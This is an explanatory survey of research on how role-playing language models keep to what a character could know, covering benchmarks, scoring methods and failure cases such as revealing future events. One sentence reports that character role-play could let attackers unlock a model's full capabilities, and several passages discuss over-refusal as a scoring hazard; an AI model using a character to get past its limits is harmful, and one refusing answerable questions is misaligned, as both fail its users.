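# Cognitive boundaries in role-playing language models: knowing what a character does not know

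## What does it mean for a model to know what its character does not know?

A role-playing model is a language model that speaks as a given character, such as Julius Caesar, Beethoven or Hermione Granger. Because it has learned from an enormous amount of text, it knows a great deal that the character could not. The standard example comes from *Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023). A person from ancient Rome who is asked how to write Python code should be confused and should not start coding. Most language models can write Python, so to play the Roman well, a model has to answer as though it could not.

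A character's cognitive boundary separates what the character could know from what it could not. A reply that shows knowledge the character could not have is one kind of character hallucination, a term for any reply that does not fit the assigned character. Saying that the model "knows" something is shorthand for saying that it answers correctly when nothing in its role prevents it from doing so.

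### How a model gets its character

Developers give a model its character in two main ways, which the survey *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls prompting and parametric training. Many systems combine the two.

A prompt is text that the developer places in the model's input before the conversation starts. It can be as short as a single line. *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested models with lines such as "You are Edward III of England, king of England." Prompts in commercial products tend to be longer. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), from the game laboratory of the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes a fixed template with slots for the character's traits, the player's nickname and relationship to the character, and special reactions that certain keywords trigger.

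Parametric training changes the model itself. Its most common form in role-play is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example inputs and the desired replies. To produce its examples, the Kuaishou team had a commercial model play 25 characters from the world of one novel while a second model played users with ten chatting styles. The team then trained a smaller model on these dialogues. One aim was to store the fictional world's lore in the smaller model's weights, so that the game would depend less on an outside database. As a side effect, the model can draw on that lore when playing any character, including characters who never learned it.

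A role-playing model uses two kinds of knowledge, parametric and contextual. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) defines parametric knowledge as what a model learns during training. Contextual knowledge is the information in the model's input when it answers, such as a character sheet, a scene description or the conversation so far.

A character's ignorance can conflict with the model's parametric or contextual knowledge. The Roman's case is parametric because knowledge of Python is in the model's weights and the prompt doesn't mention it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) gives a contextual case. A game character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. The game passes its record of the scene to the model, so the Spanish sentence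 is in the model's input and the model can translate it. The character shouldn't know what the mechanics said, but in Zhang's example it tells the companion about the mirror.

Designers can let a character use information in the input that the person it portrays could not have known. *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (2026) prints the prompt for a "Digital Einstein" that receives the current date, the user's location and a description of the webcam image, along with an instruction to use all of it.

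### Four combinations of knowledge

Whether a role-playing model should answer a question depends on the character. Whether it can answer depends on the model. The two vary independently, which gives four cases:

| | The character knows | The character does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows | Beethoven, on how his father treated him. Right behavior: answer correctly, in character. | Shakespeare, on what he does when his smartphone battery dies. Right behavior: show ignorance, in character. |
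| The model does not know | An Iron Age villager, on who leads the next settlement. Right behavior: look it up if a source exists; otherwise stay vague, or invent something plausible that nobody will take for evidence. | Socrates, on who won a football match played after the model's training ended. Right behavior: show ignorance, in character. |

When the model and the character both know something, the only mistake specific to role-play is over-refusal, which means claiming ignorance of something the character does know. For example, a model playing Beethoven over-refuses if it claims to remember nothing of his father. Scoring rules have to guard against this, since a model that refused every question would never reveal knowledge its character lacks. The rubric in *MOA* (2025), a paper on training role-playing agents, gives zero both for answering a question beyond the character's knowledge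 and for refusing one within it.

The field's problem is the Shakespeare case, in which the model has the answer, or at least a fluent one, and must not use it. Developers want an in-character refusal, a reply that shows the character's ignorance in the character's own voice. Models can do this. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, note that a model playing Darwin in 1882 denies all knowledge of DNA. Liu, An and colleagues (2024), in *Tell Me What You Don't Know*, describe a failure with Gandalf, the wizard from *The Lord of the Rings*. When asked who murdered Harry Potter's parents, Gandalf should say that the story is not part of his world, but a model may instead name the parents and then the murderer.

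The Iron Age villager presents the opposite problem. She would know who leads the next settlement, but no record may survive, so the model has only what sounds right for the period to draw on. *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (2026), a paper on historical simulation, describes a related case in which a simulated person mentioned the Atuatuci, a real tribe that Caesar documented, although the tribe appeared nowhere in the memories the researchers had supplied. The paper accepts such additions as "plausible narrative expansion" but does not count them as historical evidence. That seems the right rule for a simulation, but a history lesson would need a stricter one, because a student cannot tell a plausible invention from a documented fact.

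Gaps of this sort are common among less famous characters. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured factual precision, roughly the share of individual facts in a reply that the story supports. Among the characters of *How to Train Your Dragon*, precision was lower for less popular characters. The researchers also removed the names from their prompts, which makes it harder for the model to draw on what it learned in training. With GPT-3.5 and their own role-play method, precision on adversarial questions dropped from 0.72 to 0.56. So a developer cannot solve the Shakespeare problem simply by shutting off parametric knowledge, because that knowledge includes much of what Shakespeare is supposed to remember as well as the smartphone.

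A model playing Socrates can still answer the football question badly, even though it has no knowledge of the match to leak. It may make up a score, or it may explain that its training data ends at a certain date, which is true but not something Socrates would say.

### Why this differs from ordinary hallucination

In most writing about language models, hallucination means that the model makes something up. *SHIELDA* (2025), a paper on handling errors in AI agents, describes hallucinated facts as "fabricated without a factual basis." The corresponding good behavior is to decline a question when the model itself lacks the answer, and *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from that requirement.

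Han, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *CHARM* that in role-play the limit on knowledge belongs to the character. A model breaches this cognitive boundary when it reveals something it knows but the character does not, whereas in ordinary hallucination it invents something it does not know. Suppose a model playing Shakespeare explains that a custodian named Mr. Shaibel taught Beth Harmon, the heroine of the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*, to play chess. A fact-checker would pass the reply because it is correct, and only someone who asked what Shakespeare could have known would object. Teaching the model more facts, which ought to reduce invention, therefore does not prevent such breaches and may give the model more to reveal.

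The two faults can occur together. Sadeq and colleagues asked a model playing Anakin Skywalker, of *Star Wars*, how his friendship with Spock, of *Star Trek*, had influenced his decisions in the Clone Wars. Their baseline system answered as if the friendship were real, so its reply both included a character from another fictional universe and invented a history with him. Questions like this, which assume something false about the character's life or world, are called false-premise questions.

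A character can also be wrong about things well inside its cognitive boundary. *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2024) shows GPT-3.5 making both kinds of mistake as Isaac Newton. It denied that Marie Curie was a scientist of Newton's time, but its reply showed clear familiarity with her, although she was born more than a century after he died. It also credited the wrong person with inventing the microscope, which Newton would have known. Both replies are character hallucinations in the broad sense, but only the one about Curie crosses the cognitive boundary.

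### Recognizing the boundary and keeping to it

Han and colleagues distinguish boundary awareness from boundary compliance. Boundary awareness is the ability to say correctly, when asked, that something lies outside the character's knowledge. Boundary compliance is keeping to that limit when answering or acting as the character. A model playing Shakespeare might fail to recognize that he could not know about smartphones, which is a failure of awareness, or it might recognize this and answer a question about them anyway, which is a failure of compliance.

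They test awareness and compliance with a pair of questions. To check awareness, they ask the model, in the role of Shakespeare, "Do you know what a smartphone is?" The correct answer is no. To check compliance, they ask what he usually does when his smartphone battery dies and offer five options, of which the correct one is "I cannot answer that question." The compliance question assumes Shakespeare has a smartphone, the way people take things for granted in conversation, so the model has to object without being asked what he knows.

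A model's claim about what it knows may not match how it answers. It may deny knowing Beth Harmon and then, in a separate run, name her chess teacher. It may also claim to know her and then decline to answer. Han and colleagues call this an incidental refusal, because the model keeps the boundary without having recognized it. The first pattern was a much bigger problem in their experiments.

In both studies, "awareness" means only that the model answers a question correctly. Han and colleagues put their yes-or-no question to the model while it is in character, so the denial is itself role-play. Zhang, in the study with the Spanish-speaking mechanics, asks the model outside the role whether the character could hear and understand what was said. This is arguably the cleaner check, because a correct answer cannot come from acting alone.

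### Where the terms come from

Shao and colleagues introduced the term "character hallucination" in 2023, using the example of an ancient Roman who knows Python. They trained a separate model for each of nine characters, and included scenes in which the character is asked about something it cannot know and is baffled. When an interviewer asked the Beethoven model how to write a quicksort (a standard sorting procedure) in Python, the version trained without these scenes answered the question, while the version trained with them apologized and said it did not understand the words.

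The term "cognitive boundary" comes from a paper by Lu and colleagues, whose method, Ditto, has a model generate its own role-play training data. They use the term for the limit that a character's age, era or occupation places on the questions it can answer, and their example is Harry Potter facing the same quicksort problem. Other papers use "knowledge boundary" instead, including *Concept Incongruence* (2025), a study of how models play people who have died.

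Ditto is also the source of a more misleading term, "self-awareness." Lu and colleagues write that a good role-playing model needs it, and they report that their largest model shows it robustly. They measured whether a second language model, reading the dialogue, could pick out the character being played from four candidates, and it succeeded 90% of the time. Self-awareness in this literature therefore means that the model keeps to a consistent role, and the term usually appears alongside a requirement that the role have a sense of its own limits. It does not imply consciousness, since a model could score perfectly on this test without being conscious.

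*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) recommends describing dialogue systems in terms of role-play, so that people can use everyday words such as "belief" and "goal" for what a system does without taking it for a person. The paper compares the model more to a performer in improvisational theater, who settles into a part as the scene goes on, than to an actor who has studied the part in advance. Chen and colleagues, citing that work, add that human-sounding dialogue does not indicate consciousness.

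### Who needs a model that can keep to the boundary

Games perhaps have the most obvious need for characters with limited knowledge. Zhang points to deduction and stealth games, which depend on differences in what people know. If a character can repeat a conversation it never heard, no secret in the game is safe and a language barrier has no effect.

Humy.ai's *Social Studies AI Platform for K-12 Teachers* advertises more than 1,200 AI historical figures that students can interview and debate. A figure that discusses events that happened after its death gives students a false picture of what people at the time could foresee, even if every statement is true.

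This matters to readers of fiction too, because a character's knowledge changes during a story. Sadeq and colleagues give the example of Harry Potter, who in his first year at school should not talk about producing the Patronus charm, which he has not learned yet. *Staying In Character* (2026) uses eight novels to test whether a model playing a character answers the questions that character could answer at a given point in the plot and refuses the rest. An application that did this well would let someone halfway through a book talk to its heroine without learning how it ends.

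The boundary matters for the validity of social simulations because researchers studying how news or rumors spread need each simulated person to act only on information that has reached them. If information passes between simulated people through the model they share, the experiment no longer measures communication. Developers also increasingly have general models play characters to produce dialogues for training other models, and Zhang, Nie and colleagues warn that knowledge errors in those dialogues undermine the models trained on them.

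Liu and colleagues also raise a safety concern, that characters who fail to refuse questions beyond their knowledge may spread inaccurate information. This concern fits invented answers better than it fits their own example of Gandalf, whose account of the Potter family would be accurate. Their other argument, that such replies spoil the user's immersion, does apply to him. Some users may not want the boundary at all. Shao and colleagues, who helped name the problem, also saw an opportunity in letting great thinkers of the past draw on everything a model knows.

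## Where does a character's knowledge end, and what should it say there?

Shakespeare doesn't know about smartphones because he died about four centuries before they existed. A developer can find that limit by looking up a date. A game character who overhears two mechanics speaking Spanish misses what they say only because it doesn't know the language. To find that limit, the developer needs a record of the scene, including who was there and what each of them could hear and understand.

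### Kinds of boundary

Era is the simplest kind of boundary. Han and colleagues test it by asking 20 characters they class as historical about 30 modern concepts, such as the smartphone. They also test the boundary of a fictional universe, for example by asking Shakespeare about the television heroine Beth Harmon, though that question also tests era because she is modern. When only the universe differs, one character may still know about another. Hermione Granger could not have met Spock, but she could easily have seen him on television, since she comes from a non-magical family and grows up in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s.

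What a fictional character knows also depends on the point they have reached in the story. *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) places 14 characters from four series of novels at particular moments, such as Hermione at Christmas in her first year at school. If an interviewer asks a first-year Harry Potter who his wife is, he should not know, even though the model playing him has learned that he marries Ginny Weasley. The researchers argue that a character who does not know its own fate draws users further into the story. Fans who write new adventures for a character also need it to start from a definite moment.

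Two characters at the same point in the story can know different things. Harry receives an Invisibility Cloak on his first Christmas at Hogwarts. Ahn and colleagues ask models playing Ron and Hermione whether they saw it happen. Ron should say yes and Hermione no, because only Ron was there. But Harry could tell Hermione about the cloak the next time they meet, so her absence doesn't establish that she doesn't know about it. The researchers blur this distinction between seeing and knowing a little in their prompt, which describes a character who was not present as "likely unaware" of the information.

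A character can also be present and miss something. Zhang covers four cases: speech the character cannot hear, speech in a language it does not understand, an action it cannot see, and a private message it cannot read. The character can usually still notice that something happened. For example, it may see a friend put something away without seeing what it was. It should be able to say so, because reporting that nothing happened is as wrong as naming the hidden object.

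A character's occupation and skills limit what it can do. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs*, build characters from a career, an aspiration, traits and skills, and one of their scores measures whether a reply stays within the character's knowledge and skills. A village carpenter may know that surgeons amputate legs but be unable to explain how. A character can also be more skilled than the model playing it. In 2023, when models were weak at mathematics, Shao and colleagues gave the example of a model that plays a mathematician but cannot solve the hard problems. They asked only that it have views on mathematics and show some taste in research.

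### The boundary as a set

Most of these kinds fit into one piece of notation. Let K(c, t) stand for the set of facts that character c could know at time t, where t is a calendar date for a historical person and a point in the plot for a fictional one. Let W(c, t) stand for everything that has happened or existed in c's world up to t. A character cannot know what has not happened yet, or what happens only in some other world, so

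K(c, t) ⊆ W(c, t).

The date and the world fix W, so they settle the era, universe and point in the story. Quicksort is outside W for Beethoven whatever he did with his life, and Harry's marriage is outside W for every first-year at his school. Time travelers are an exception. Han and colleagues' characters include Julián Martínez, a time-traveling agent from a Spanish television series, and no single calendar date can fix his W.

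Absence and perception concern facts inside W. Everyone at Harry's school shares the same W on Christmas Day, and only a record of who witnessed what separates Ron from Hermione. *Staying In Character* comes closest to this notation. It attaches to each fact f a set V(f) of the characters who can know it, and it lets a character c draw only on

F_c = {f ∈ F : c ∈ V(f)},

where F is the set of all facts on record for the novel. For the test questions, the researchers judge V at the moment in the story when the question comes up, so F_c then depends on time just as K does.

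A character can enter V(f) in four ways: taking part, observing, belonging to an organization that shares the information, and common knowledge. In *A Study in Scarlet*, Stangerson knows that Drebber went to Euston Station because he went with him, and Jefferson Hope knows because he followed them and watched. Members of the Reform Club in *Around the World in Eighty Days* know that Phileas Fogg's photograph hangs there because anyone in the club can see it. Everyone in *Tom Sawyer* knows that summer evenings are long. Tracking who knows about the photograph requires a list of club members, while common knowledge like the length of summer evenings can go unrecorded.

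*Concept Incongruence* asks 100 role-played historical figures about presidents of the United States, using only each figure's year of death as the limit of their knowledge. This works because the answers are public news. The same method could not show whether Marilyn Monroe knew what two studio executives had said about her in private.

Skills do not fit the notation well, because being able to swim is not the same as knowing a fact. A full description of a character would need a separate list of abilities. It would also need a list of false beliefs, since characters act on those too. In *Dracula*, Dr. John Seward treats Lucy Westenra for a mysterious illness because he does not know that a vampire is drinking her blood.

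### Why nobody can write the set out in full

The main obstacle is that character profiles describe what characters know but seldom what they don't. Yang and colleagues give the profile of an invented astronaut, Zephyr Orion. He is 28, materialistic and outgoing, paints as a hobby, lives in a modern apartment and has a younger sister who also wants to be an astronaut. Even the entry for his advantages and disadvantages lists only that he makes a great team player. The profile doesn't show whether he speaks Russian, which real astronauts learn for the International Space Station, or whether he could name a painter. A user could reasonably ask about either, and the model would have to make up an answer.

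Fiction has similar gaps, because novelists leave out what readers can supply for themselves. J. K. Rowling does not need to say that Hermione, whose parents are dentists, can use a telephone. She does show that Ron cannot, by having him shout into one, but such open displays of ignorance are rare, and this one is there for comedy.

When a text doesn't show whether a character knows something, researchers have to decide whether to assume that he doesn't. One question in *Staying In Character* asks Dr. Seward whom Lucy was imitating in private before her illness worsened. The answer is her friend Mina, but Lucy wrote that in her diary, and nothing at that point in the novel indicates that Seward has found out. *Staying In Character* therefore expects him to refuse. This treats a lack of evidence as ignorance, which is sensible for a private diary but much less so for common knowledge such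 as the price of bread. The right answer could also change later in the book, when the characters pool their diaries and letters.

Sometimes a profile doesn't specify when the character is living. Han and colleagues place Rocky Balboa, the boxer from the *Rocky* films, in their historical group, which is meant for characters from before 1900. So when they ask him whether he knows what a smartphone is, the answer they count as correct is "no". That answer fits the first film, from 1976. But Rocky is also a character in *Creed*, which came out in 2015 and is set in the present, and by then he could hardly have avoided smartphones. His profile names the film series but gives no date.

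Researchers tend to leave out doubtful cases. *Staying In Character* discards every question on which a character's access to the fact is borderline, and leaves independent checks of its labels to future work. It remains unclear how often two careful readers would draw the boundary in the same place. *MOA* instead counts a topic as within the character's knowledge whenever the reference answer answers the question, so whoever wrote that answer sets the boundary.

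### Ten questions for Isaac Newton

A single character can show how the cases shade from clear to disputable. Take Isaac Newton in London in 1700, when he is 57 and runs the Royal Mint, and suppose that a user asks him the following:

| Question | Does Newton know? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| What is your *Principia* about? | Yes | He wrote it and published it in 1687. |
| What do you do when your smartphone battery dies? | No | The date. |
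| Who are Hermione Granger's best friends? | No | The date, and the fact that she belongs to a fictional world. |
| How did it feel when Queen Anne knighted you? | No | The date, but only just. She knighted him in 1705. |
| What did the two men at the next table just whisper? | Only if he heard them | A record of the scene. |
| What has Johann Bernoulli written to Leibniz about you? | Only if someone told him | A record of who saw the letters. |
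| What does a loaf of bread cost? | Almost certainly | Common sense. His profile is unlikely to give the price, so the model may have to guess it. |
| Can you swim? | Unclear | Perhaps a detailed biography. A typical character profile would not help. |
| Will the comet of 1682 come back? | Arguably | Edmond Halley published his prediction in 1705, but he had shared his suspicion with Newton by letter in 1695. |
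| What would you do with a machine that follows written instructions to calculate? | Disputable | How much a character may work out for itself. |

A developer who relied on publication dates would wrongly exclude Halley's idea about the comet from Newton's knowledge. It was published five years after the date at which the character is set, but Newton had already known of it for five years by then.

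The hardest question is what a character should say about something beyond its knowledge. Newton never saw an electronic computer, but in his time the word "computer" already meant a person who does calculations, and Leibniz had shown the Royal Society a calculating machine in 1673. Newton could follow much of an explanation, and he might suggest using the machine to calculate tables of the Moon's motion. A model would portray him poorly if it made him merely baffled or had him propose the transistor.

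K(c, t) therefore has to include some of what a character could infer, but it is hard to say how much. If it included everything that follows from what Newton knows, he would already know theorems that took mathematicians another three centuries to find. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. If it included no inferences, he could not add two numbers he had never added before. As a practical compromise, the prompt in *Staying In Character* lets a character go slightly beyond the facts it has, as long as it does so visibly and in its own voice.

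A character's knowledge also grows during a conversation. Once the user has explained what a smartphone does, Newton knows that much, and it would be odd for him to claim ignorance of it two questions later.

### What should the character say?

Bafflement is a fitting response when a character is asked about something it has never heard of. Shao and colleagues wanted their characters to show "ignorance and bewilderment," as their Beethoven character did when asked about quicksort. ChatGPT did less well in the same role. It said it was not familiar with Python, but then compared arranging notes in a piece of music to arranging elements in a sorting algorithm, which showed that it had understood the question.

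RoleKE-Bench, a test by Zhang and colleagues, has 990 questions with planted errors, half of which involve something the character could not know. For that half, a second language model passes replies that show confusion or curiosity and fails replies such as "I don't know about A because A is beyond my era."

The only reason the researchers give the judge is that such an explanation is not true to the character. A fuller reason is that only someone who knows what A is could say when it appeared. In the researchers' example, Socrates cannot know that the programming language Python dates from the twentieth century. For all he knows, it is a foreign custom or something to do with Delphi, which the Greeks also called Pytho, so he can ask what the word means but has no basis for saying that it comes from the future.

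This rule works well for immersive fiction, though it has exceptions. If the question contains a date, as in "Who won the election of 2024?", Newton can work out that the event lies in his future. Some researchers also want replies that the rule forbids. Liu and colleagues want Gandalf to say that Harry Potter's story is not part of his world, which only someone who knew the story could tell. A model trained on such replies could lose marks on RoleKE-Bench. Zhang and colleagues are not quite consistent either, since elsewhere in their paper they accept refusal as well as confusion. A teacher might prefer the forbidden reply, because a student who meets only puzzlement may not realize that computers came after Newton's time.

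Dr. Seward knows Lucy well but lacks one fact about her, so he should not sound baffled when asked about it. He can say he does not know, or offer a guess and call it a guess. Multiple-choice tests leave little room for such answers. Han and colleagues provide one fixed refusal, and they plan later tests that would also allow for uncertainty, requests for clarification and partial answers.

A character should correct a false premise if they know better. When Ahn and colleagues ask Harry how he became a Slytherin, he should reply that he is a Gryffindor. If a question describes Karl Amenda as Beethoven's violin teacher, Beethoven should object that Amenda was his friend. Zhang and colleagues report that a model missed this error with each of three standard prompting methods.

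Ahn and colleagues wrote no false-premise questions about the future, reasoning that a character cannot correct a mistake about events it has not lived through. But a character can still deny that those events have happened. In one of their sample answers, the interviewer asks Harry, who is at the end of his first year, how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car to school after failing to get through the barrier at King's Cross. That happens at the start of their second year. Harry replies that he doesn't know what the interviewer is talking about and that he and Ron haven't tried to go through the barrier.

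In some replies, the character claims ignorance and then answers anyway. *Concept Incongruence* gives an example in which Marilyn Monroe says she doesn't know who the 41st president was because she died in 1962, then adds that it was George H. W. Bush. In a reply from a model playing Marie Curie, she says she doesn't know who the 46th president is, offers to ask her husband, and reports back that it is Joe Biden. Pierre Curie died before his wife, in 1906, so he should know even less than she does.

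A correct refusal can also be dull. Ahn and colleagues used a language model to judge characters' replies, and it gave somewhat lower personality scores to the methods that made characters plead ignorance more often. The researchers suspect that the judge favored characters who disclosed information freely, but they admit that a profession of ignorance sometimes shows little personality. Better replies draw on the character's own world. If a user mentioned a dead battery, Newton could ask how a row of cannon can die, since that is what the word "battery" meant to him.

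### Should the boundary always hold?

All of this assumes that the user wants a character who stays in its own time, but some users would rather have a Beethoven who can discuss the present. *Concept Incongruence* expects characters to know nothing of events after their death, but it also finds it plausible to read the same instruction as describing a role that transcends time. On that reading, the character answers as accurately as the model would without a role. The paper leaves open which behavior is desirable, and notes that two of the four models it tested, Gemma and GPT-4.1, seem to follow the second reading.

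Shao and colleagues also see promise in great minds with modern knowledge, but in the same paragraph of their paper they call character hallucination a critical issue. They warn that it makes the performance less believable and could let attackers use a character to unlock the model's full capabilities.

There is a good case for the wider reading. Someone who asks Beethoven about synthesizers probably wants his taste and temper applied to something new, which won't happen if he only asks what a synthesizer is. In the notation above, this user wants K(Beethoven, today), the knowledge of a composer who has somehow lived on and kept up. That still leaves open, for example, whether he knows that he is dead, or that Europe took its anthem from his Ninth Symphony. His opinions would also be invented. The real Beethoven left no view on synthesizers, so the model's guess may be entertaining, but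 it isn't evidence of what he would have thought.

A detective game or a history lesson needs the stricter reading, but the character's name alone does not show which reading the user wants. The rubric in *MOA* allows for this by not requiring a model to refuse when it has to answer anyway. *Concept Incongruence* proposes that developers choose a behavior through their training data, or that models ask users what they want. Asking could work well in an open-ended chat, but it would break the illusion in a game. A game's designer is better placed to decide in advance, by stating in the prompt the character's date and whether the character may know about anything later.

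## How is boundary-keeping measured?

To test whether a model keeps to the limits of a character's knowledge, researchers ask it questions while it plays the character, then score its replies. A poor model can look good if the questions are too easy, or if they cover only what the character knows or only what the character doesn't know. The scoring can also be wrong, passing replies that a careful reader would fail or failing replies that the reader would pass.

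### Three ways to score a reply

Suppose an interviewer asks a model playing first-year Harry Potter who his wife is. In an open interview, the model replies in its own words, and a second language model, called the judge, decides whether the reply stays within what Harry could know. This resembles how people use role-playing models, and a judge can accept a good refusal however it is worded. But unless the researchers tell the judge when Harry marries, it has to rely on its memory of the novels, which may be incomplete. It may also favor a certain style of reply, or replies from models related to it.

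Han and colleagues use multiple-choice questions, which need no judge because a program can check which of the five options the model picked. However, the option "I cannot answer that question" reminds the model that it can refuse, and it would rarely get such a reminder in conversation. A model that guesses at random would also score 20%, and the format doesn't test whether the model can refuse in the character's voice.

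Zhou, Huang and colleagues argue in *CHARACTERBENCH*, a 2025 benchmark, that multiple choice oversimplifies role-play. They had people chat with ten models and rate them, then checked how well three benchmarks reproduced the resulting ranking. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, their own benchmark reached 0.73. SocialBench, which uses multiple choice, reached 0.38, and CharacterEval, in which models write open replies, reached 0.21. Open replies therefore do not guarantee a good test, though the comparison covers only ten models and measures role-play in general.

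The third way is to apply a fixed rule to an open reply. A program could fail any reply to the question about Harry's wife that contains the name "Ginny." Such a rule is easy to run and always gives the same result. However, it would wrongly fail a reply in which Harry asks whether Ron's little sister Ginny is behind the question, and wrongly pass one in which he says he married his best friend's sister. Other rules measure how much wording a reply shares with a reference answer. Ahn and colleagues point out that these detect hallucination only indirectly. A good refusal may share hardly any words with the reference.

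### Testing a character at one moment in its story

Ahn and colleagues' benchmark, TimeChara, uses open interviews. Its 10,895 test items come from the *Harry Potter*, *Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *Hunger Games* novels and place 14 characters at 219 points in their stories. Unlike the Python question for Beethoven, TimeChara's questions all come from the character's own story, so their vocabulary doesn't reveal which topics are beyond the character's knowledge.

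The researchers built most of the benchmark automatically. They had GPT-4 summarize scenes from the novels in one sentence each and list who was there. They turned these summaries into questions in three ways. Some questions fit the summary into one of 18 templates, such as "Tell me your feelings when..." Others are free-form questions about who did what, or why. For the false-premise questions, a model altered the summary, for example by swapping a character or a location, and then wrote a question based on the false version.

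Finally, the researchers paired each question with a character and a point in the story. Book and chapter numbers show whether the event has happened yet, and the list of participants shows whether the character was there. One scene can produce several items. The flight to school in the enchanted car hasn't happened yet for a first-year Harry. In their second year, Ron should remember being in the car and Hermione should say she wasn't. The researchers also checked the material by hand and threw out about a sixth of the summaries and more than a fifth of the false-premise questions.

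The researchers tested models on a sample of 600 items because judging every reply would have been expensive. For each item, the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, received a note on what the character knew and scored the reply 0 or 1. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the best model they tested, with a plain prompt and with the researchers' method, Narrative-Experts.

| Type of question | Items in TimeChara | What the character should do | Plain prompt | Narrative-Experts |
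|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future event | 2,923 | Show no knowledge of it | 46% | 94.5% |
| Past event, character absent | 1,886 | Not claim to have been there | 74% | 84% |
| Past event, character present | 3,459 | Remember being there | 90% | 83% |
| General knowledge of the past | 2,627, of which 1,248 have a false premise | Answer correctly and reject any false premise | 65.5% | 68.5% |
| Average over the sample | | | 64.5% | 82.2% |

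These scores show where models had difficulty in 2024, not what current models can do. GPT-4o remembered the novels well, but it revealed later events more than half the time, even though its prompt told it not to mention anything after the character's point in the story. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo got 74% of the ordinary general-knowledge questions right, but only 44% of those with a false premise.

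Most failures involved events in the near future. In a further experiment, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo play Harry or Hermione at the start of each of their seven school years and asked it 15 questions about events late in the last *Harry Potter* novel. The model kept to the boundary on 14 or 15 of the questions when the events were at least a year away, but on only 7 when they were due later that school year. A benchmark with questions only about the distant future may therefore overstate how reliable a model would be in a story.

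Narrative-Experts separates working out what the character knows from playing the character. The model first names the book and chapter that the question refers to, and the method compares this with the character's current point in the story. If the event comes later, the method adds a note to the prompt that the event is in the character's future and that the model should not answer. If the event comes earlier, the model lists everyone who was in the scene. If the character is not on the list, the method adds a note telling the model not to imply that the character was there. The model then replies in character. The extra steps make each reply slower and more expensive.

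The researchers also tried adding passages from the novels to the prompt. This alone lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score on future events from 46.5% to 33.5%, presumably because some of the passages described those events. Combining the passages with Narrative-Experts, and removing later ones before the character spoke, raised GPT-4o's average to 87.5%. The combination helped GPT-3.5 much less. GPT-3.5 correctly identified 89.5% of the future events as future, but in character it kept to the boundary on only 46% of them, so it often revealed an event right after being warned about it.

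### Why a refusal score needs a second score

Suppose a test has 100 questions that the character cannot answer and 100 that it can. Model A always refuses, Model B never does, and Model C usually makes the right choice:

| | Outside the boundary: correctly refused | Inside the boundary: correctly answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Model B | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Model C | 80% | 90% | 85% |

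If researchers reported only refusals, Model A would score highest, although it would be useless as a character. Pooling all the questions into one score does not always solve the problem. If the test had 900 questions outside the boundary and 100 inside it, Model A would get 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, while Model C would get 720 + 90 = 810, or 81%. Researchers therefore need to report the scores for the two kinds of question separately.

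A model that always said it didn't know would also average at least 50% on TimeChara, because half of the benchmark's 600 sampled questions concern future events or events that the character missed. That is more than GPT-3.5 (44.2%) or the small open model Mistral 7B (46.8%) averaged with a plain prompt.

A second score, for remembering events the character witnessed, helps to distinguish restraint from ignorance. Mistral 7B scored higher than GPT-3.5 on avoiding future events (44.5% against 29%), but much lower on remembering witnessed ones (63% against 91%), so it may simply have had less knowledge to give away.

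A refusal score would have hidden a drawback of Narrative-Experts. On the sampled questions, the method gave GPT-4o 97 more correct replies about the future but 7 fewer about events the character had witnessed, because it sometimes mistook a past event for a future one or treated a character who was present as absent. The gain outweighs the loss, which could be partly chance because only 100 questions covered witnessed events, though GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B also lost five or six points on them.

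### Questions with planted errors

Zhang and colleagues based the flawed questions in RoleKE-Bench on the Wikipedia articles of nine characters, including Newton, Socrates and Lord Voldemort. GPT-4o turned the articles into short first-person memories, such as Newton's memory of obtaining his degree at Cambridge in August 1665. It then wrote two false versions of each memory and turned them into questions. A known knowledge error changes something the character would know, such as the year of Newton's degree, to 1663 in this example. An unknown knowledge error introduces something beyond the character's knowledge, such as Newton graduating from Tsinghua, a university founded in Beijing in 1911. Three graduate students checked the results and kept only pairs in which both versions worked.

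A model passes on a known error by correcting it. None of the 21 models did well on either known or unknown errors. GPT-4o caught 44% of the known errors and 52% of the unknown ones. Llama 3 70B had the best score on unknown errors, at 65%, but caught only 33% of the known ones. Models did especially badly on questions about a character's opinions. GPT-4o passed only 24% of those containing an unknown error, perhaps because asking for an opinion prompts the model to give one.

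The paper's average of 60% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on known errors needs correcting. The model's scores on the four types of question behind that average range from 43% to 57%, and their average, weighted by the number of questions, is about 47%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that errors about familiar knowledge are harder for models to detect, by about 15 percentage points. They suggest that models represent a question with one wrong detail almost the same way as the correct version, and they found support for this in the internal activations of Llama 3 8B. A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be how small the researchers made the known errors. A model must remember exactly when Newton graduated to catch the wrong year, but to catch Tsinghua it only has to recognize that a modern Chinese university doesn't belong in his life.

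The proposed remedy, Self-Recollection and Self-Doubt, has the model first restate who the character is. In the self-recollection step, the model writes down three memories related to the question instead of answering it. These memories serve as search terms to find passages in the character's Wikipedia article. In the self-doubt step, the model uses those passages to criticize the question. It then answers in character, with the earlier output and a few example answers in its prompt.

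| Model | Known errors caught, plain prompt | Known errors caught, new method | Unknown errors handled, plain prompt | Unknown errors handled, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 74% | 25% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Qwen2 7B | 15% | 63% | 30% | 81% |

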